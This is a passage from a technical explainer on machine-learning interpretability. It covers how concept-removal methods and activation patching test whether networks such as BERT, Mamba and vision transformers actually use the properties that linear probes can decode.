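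The dependency result is hard to interpret because removing 738 random directions from a 768-entry activation did nearly as much damage. The result for the 12 tags is clearer. Probes could predict these tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing them had the largest effect at layer 11, where the model's accuracy fell by 41 points. When the tags were removed from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, so those layers had evidently recovered the tags from information that the linear projection didn't remove.

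### When removal takes out the wrong thing

A drop in performance is evidence that the model uses a property only if the projection removed that property and little else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a projection can fail to meet this condition even when the property has its own features that predict it perfectly. Their proof concerns max-margin probes, which put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Such a probe also uses a correlated feature if that feature separates the examples nearest the boundary.

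Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with gender and profession. Suppose the sign of an activation's first entry gives a person's profession and the sign of the second gives their gender. The data are (3, 4), (3, 9), (−3, 9) and their negatives. If a gender probe uses only the second entry, the nearest examples are 4 units from its boundary. Using the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead increases that distance to 5 units, the largest possible. Max-margin training therefore produces a probe that relies partly on profession.

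Projecting it out turns (3, 9) into (−2.4, 1.8), which reverses the profession, and turns (3, 4) into (0, 0). The accuracy of a classifier that predicts profession from the first entry alone drops from 100% to 50%, although the classifier never used gender. Gender is also still partly readable, because the sign of the first entry now reveals it for four of the six people.

Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data where the concept never varied, so training did not encourage them to use it, and then applied repeated projection to remove the concept. For a classifier that detected contradictions in MultiNLI, the concept was the presence of negation words. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the projection, so an amnesic test would have wrongly indicated that it relied on negation. Comparing the result with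 the removal of random directions is a poor safeguard against this error, because random directions rarely line up with the correlated feature. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing the removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept, whose accuracy should not fall.

### Refitting the probe after removal

Many studies project out just one direction, which may remove too little. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested this on small transformers and recurrent-style networks, including Mamba. At each position in a sequence, the networks had to output either the parity of the bits so far or the current nesting depth of brackets. The input determines both labels, and probes reached ceiling accuracy on both, with 1.000 for depth and at least 0.9997 for parity. Control probes, trained on label sequences shuffled across inputs, stayed at their baselines of about 0.24 for depth and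 0.50 for parity. These results show that the real labels can be decoded, but not that the networks use them.

Jiang projected the probe's direction out of the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. For bracket depth in a transformer, the original and new probes both had an accuracy of 1.000. For parity in a Mamba network, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

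Jiang explains this with an activation that stores a label y twice, as (y, y). If the probe uses the first entry, projection leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read the label from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if later layers use the first entry and stays the same if they use the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs the label, because the label is still available in both cases.

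Saturation is also a problem because the effect of ablation can depend on an arbitrary choice among layers where probes do equally well. In Jiang's four-layer Mamba networks, removing the bracket-depth direction reduced above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at one layer where depth was perfectly decodable and had no effect at the next such layer.

Jiang proposes removing the direction a probe finds, fitting a new probe, and repeating until a new probe does no better than chance, then comparing the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size. On parity, four of the five kinds of network lost between 78% and 97% of their above-chance accuracy under this procedure, while removing random subspaces caused a loss of at most 2.4%. According to the main text, removing only one direction caused a loss of at most 4.9%, but an appendix gives drops of about 19% and 32% for two of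 the parity networks.

The large drops on parity are less informative than they look. Most of these erasures were at the last layer, which feeds almost directly into the network's output layer. The output layer is a linear classifier for the same label, so if no linear probe can find the label, the output layer will usually fail too. One Mamba network kept its accuracy even though a new probe scored only 51%, presumably because a nonlinear trace of the label survived. The bracket results are better evidence because they come from earlier layers. In the transformer's first layer, removing 32 probe directions eliminated 83% of above-chance accuracy, while removing 32 random directions eliminated 4%. But the erasure was incomplete, since a new probe was still 31% accurate after 100 directions were removed.

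### Choosing a better direction to remove

Removing one direction can be enough to stop a linear probe from predicting a two-valued label, if that direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations. In the (y, y) example, the difference is (1, 1), and projecting it out leaves (0, 0) for every input. More generally, projecting out the difference gives both groups the same average activation, which reduces a logistic regression to guessing, as in the study of reasoning modes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) introduced this method as mean projection. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing the linear relation to the label with the smallest possible change to the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE also removes at most one direction for a two-valued label, measured after rescaling the activations to have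 equal variance in every direction.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removal; accuracy before removal was again 94.1%.

| Method | 45 tags: removed | 45 tags: random control | 12 tags: removed | 12 tags: random control |
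|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 14.6% | 4.9% | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the 45 tags, repeated projection removed 765 directions, and removing as many random directions did even more damage. The other two methods removed 45 directions, and removing 45 random ones did almost no damage. The newer results therefore support the claim that BERT's word predictions depend on part of speech, but accuracy falls by only 23 to 29 points, compared with about 80 under repeated projection.

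Kumar and colleagues' objection still applies, because equalising the averages also removes other features that correlate with the tags. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct tags and training it further, which raised accuracy to about 97%. That suggests the model was missing little besides the tags, but since 97% is above the original accuracy, the extra training must have helped too.

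### Swapping activations between inputs

Another approach is to replace an activation with one from a different input. In activation swapping, usually called activation patching, a researcher runs the network on a source input s and a target input t. At a chosen layer and position i, the researcher overwrites the target's activation with the source's,

hₜ,ᵢ ← hₛ,ᵢ

and lets the remaining layers run. If the output moves towards the source's output, it depends on something at that position that differs between the two inputs.

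*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) combined swapping with linear probes in a vision transformer that counts up to ten black shapes. The network has one position for each patch of the image and a separate classification position that it answers from. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing objects predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the activations at those patches didn't change the answer. At the very last layer, the network can't use the count decodable from the patches, because the output layer reads only the classification position.

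In the middle layers, by contrast, probes on object patches predicted the count poorly, even though the activations there affected the model's answer. Huang and Chang took an image with two objects, A and B, and another with only A. When they copied A's activation from the first image to the second, the answer changed from 1 to 2, although A was present in both. The probes' low accuracy may be partly due to the small training set, which had about 750 examples for activations with 768 entries.

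If swapping an activation changes the model's answer, that doesn't show which property was responsible, because the swap replaces everything the activation encodes. The activation for A might encode the count or just some sign that another object is present. Swapping middle-layer patches from a four-object image into a one-object version never raised the answer to 4, so the signal isn't simply an exact count. Using pairs of inputs that differ only in the property of interest narrows the possibilities.

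Positive results can also be trivial near the output. Jiang swapped one position in the second-to-last layer of a larger Mamba model and recovered 97.5% of the difference in output scores on parity and 98.4% on bracket depth. At the last layer the recovery was necessarily 100%, because the output at that position depends on nothing else.

To test the probe's own direction, a researcher can swap only the component along it:

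h′ = hₜ + ((hₛ − hₜ)·ŵ)ŵ

Even such a swap can mislead, because it can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant (Makelov and colleagues, 2024, as reported by Jiang). For example, suppose the first entry of an activation holds the label but no later layer reads it, while later layers do read the second entry, which is always 0. If the source is (1, 0), the target is (−1, 0) and the direction is (1, 1)/√2, replacing the target's component along that direction with the source's produces (0, 1). The output changes because the second entry is no longer 0, even though the network never uses the label at this point in normal operation.

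A probe's direction may also mix features that the network uses with features that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into many separate features and finds that removing features that both the probe and the model use flips the model's output much more often than removing the same number that only the probe uses.

A negative result means the output didn't depend on the difference at that position, for those inputs, with everything else unchanged. The network may still use the label from somewhere else. Suppose two positions each hold a copy of a label, 0 or 1, and the output is the larger of the two. If both copies are 1, replacing one with a 0 doesn't change the output, but if both are 0, replacing one with a 1 does. Swapping in both directions, or at several positions together, can therefore reveal a dependence that a single swap misses. Later layers can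 also overwrite the swapped activation. Huang and Chang suggest this happened in the middle layers of their network, where probes on the classification position were over 90% accurate but swapping the activation there had no effect, perhaps because the object patches were still sending it new information about the count.
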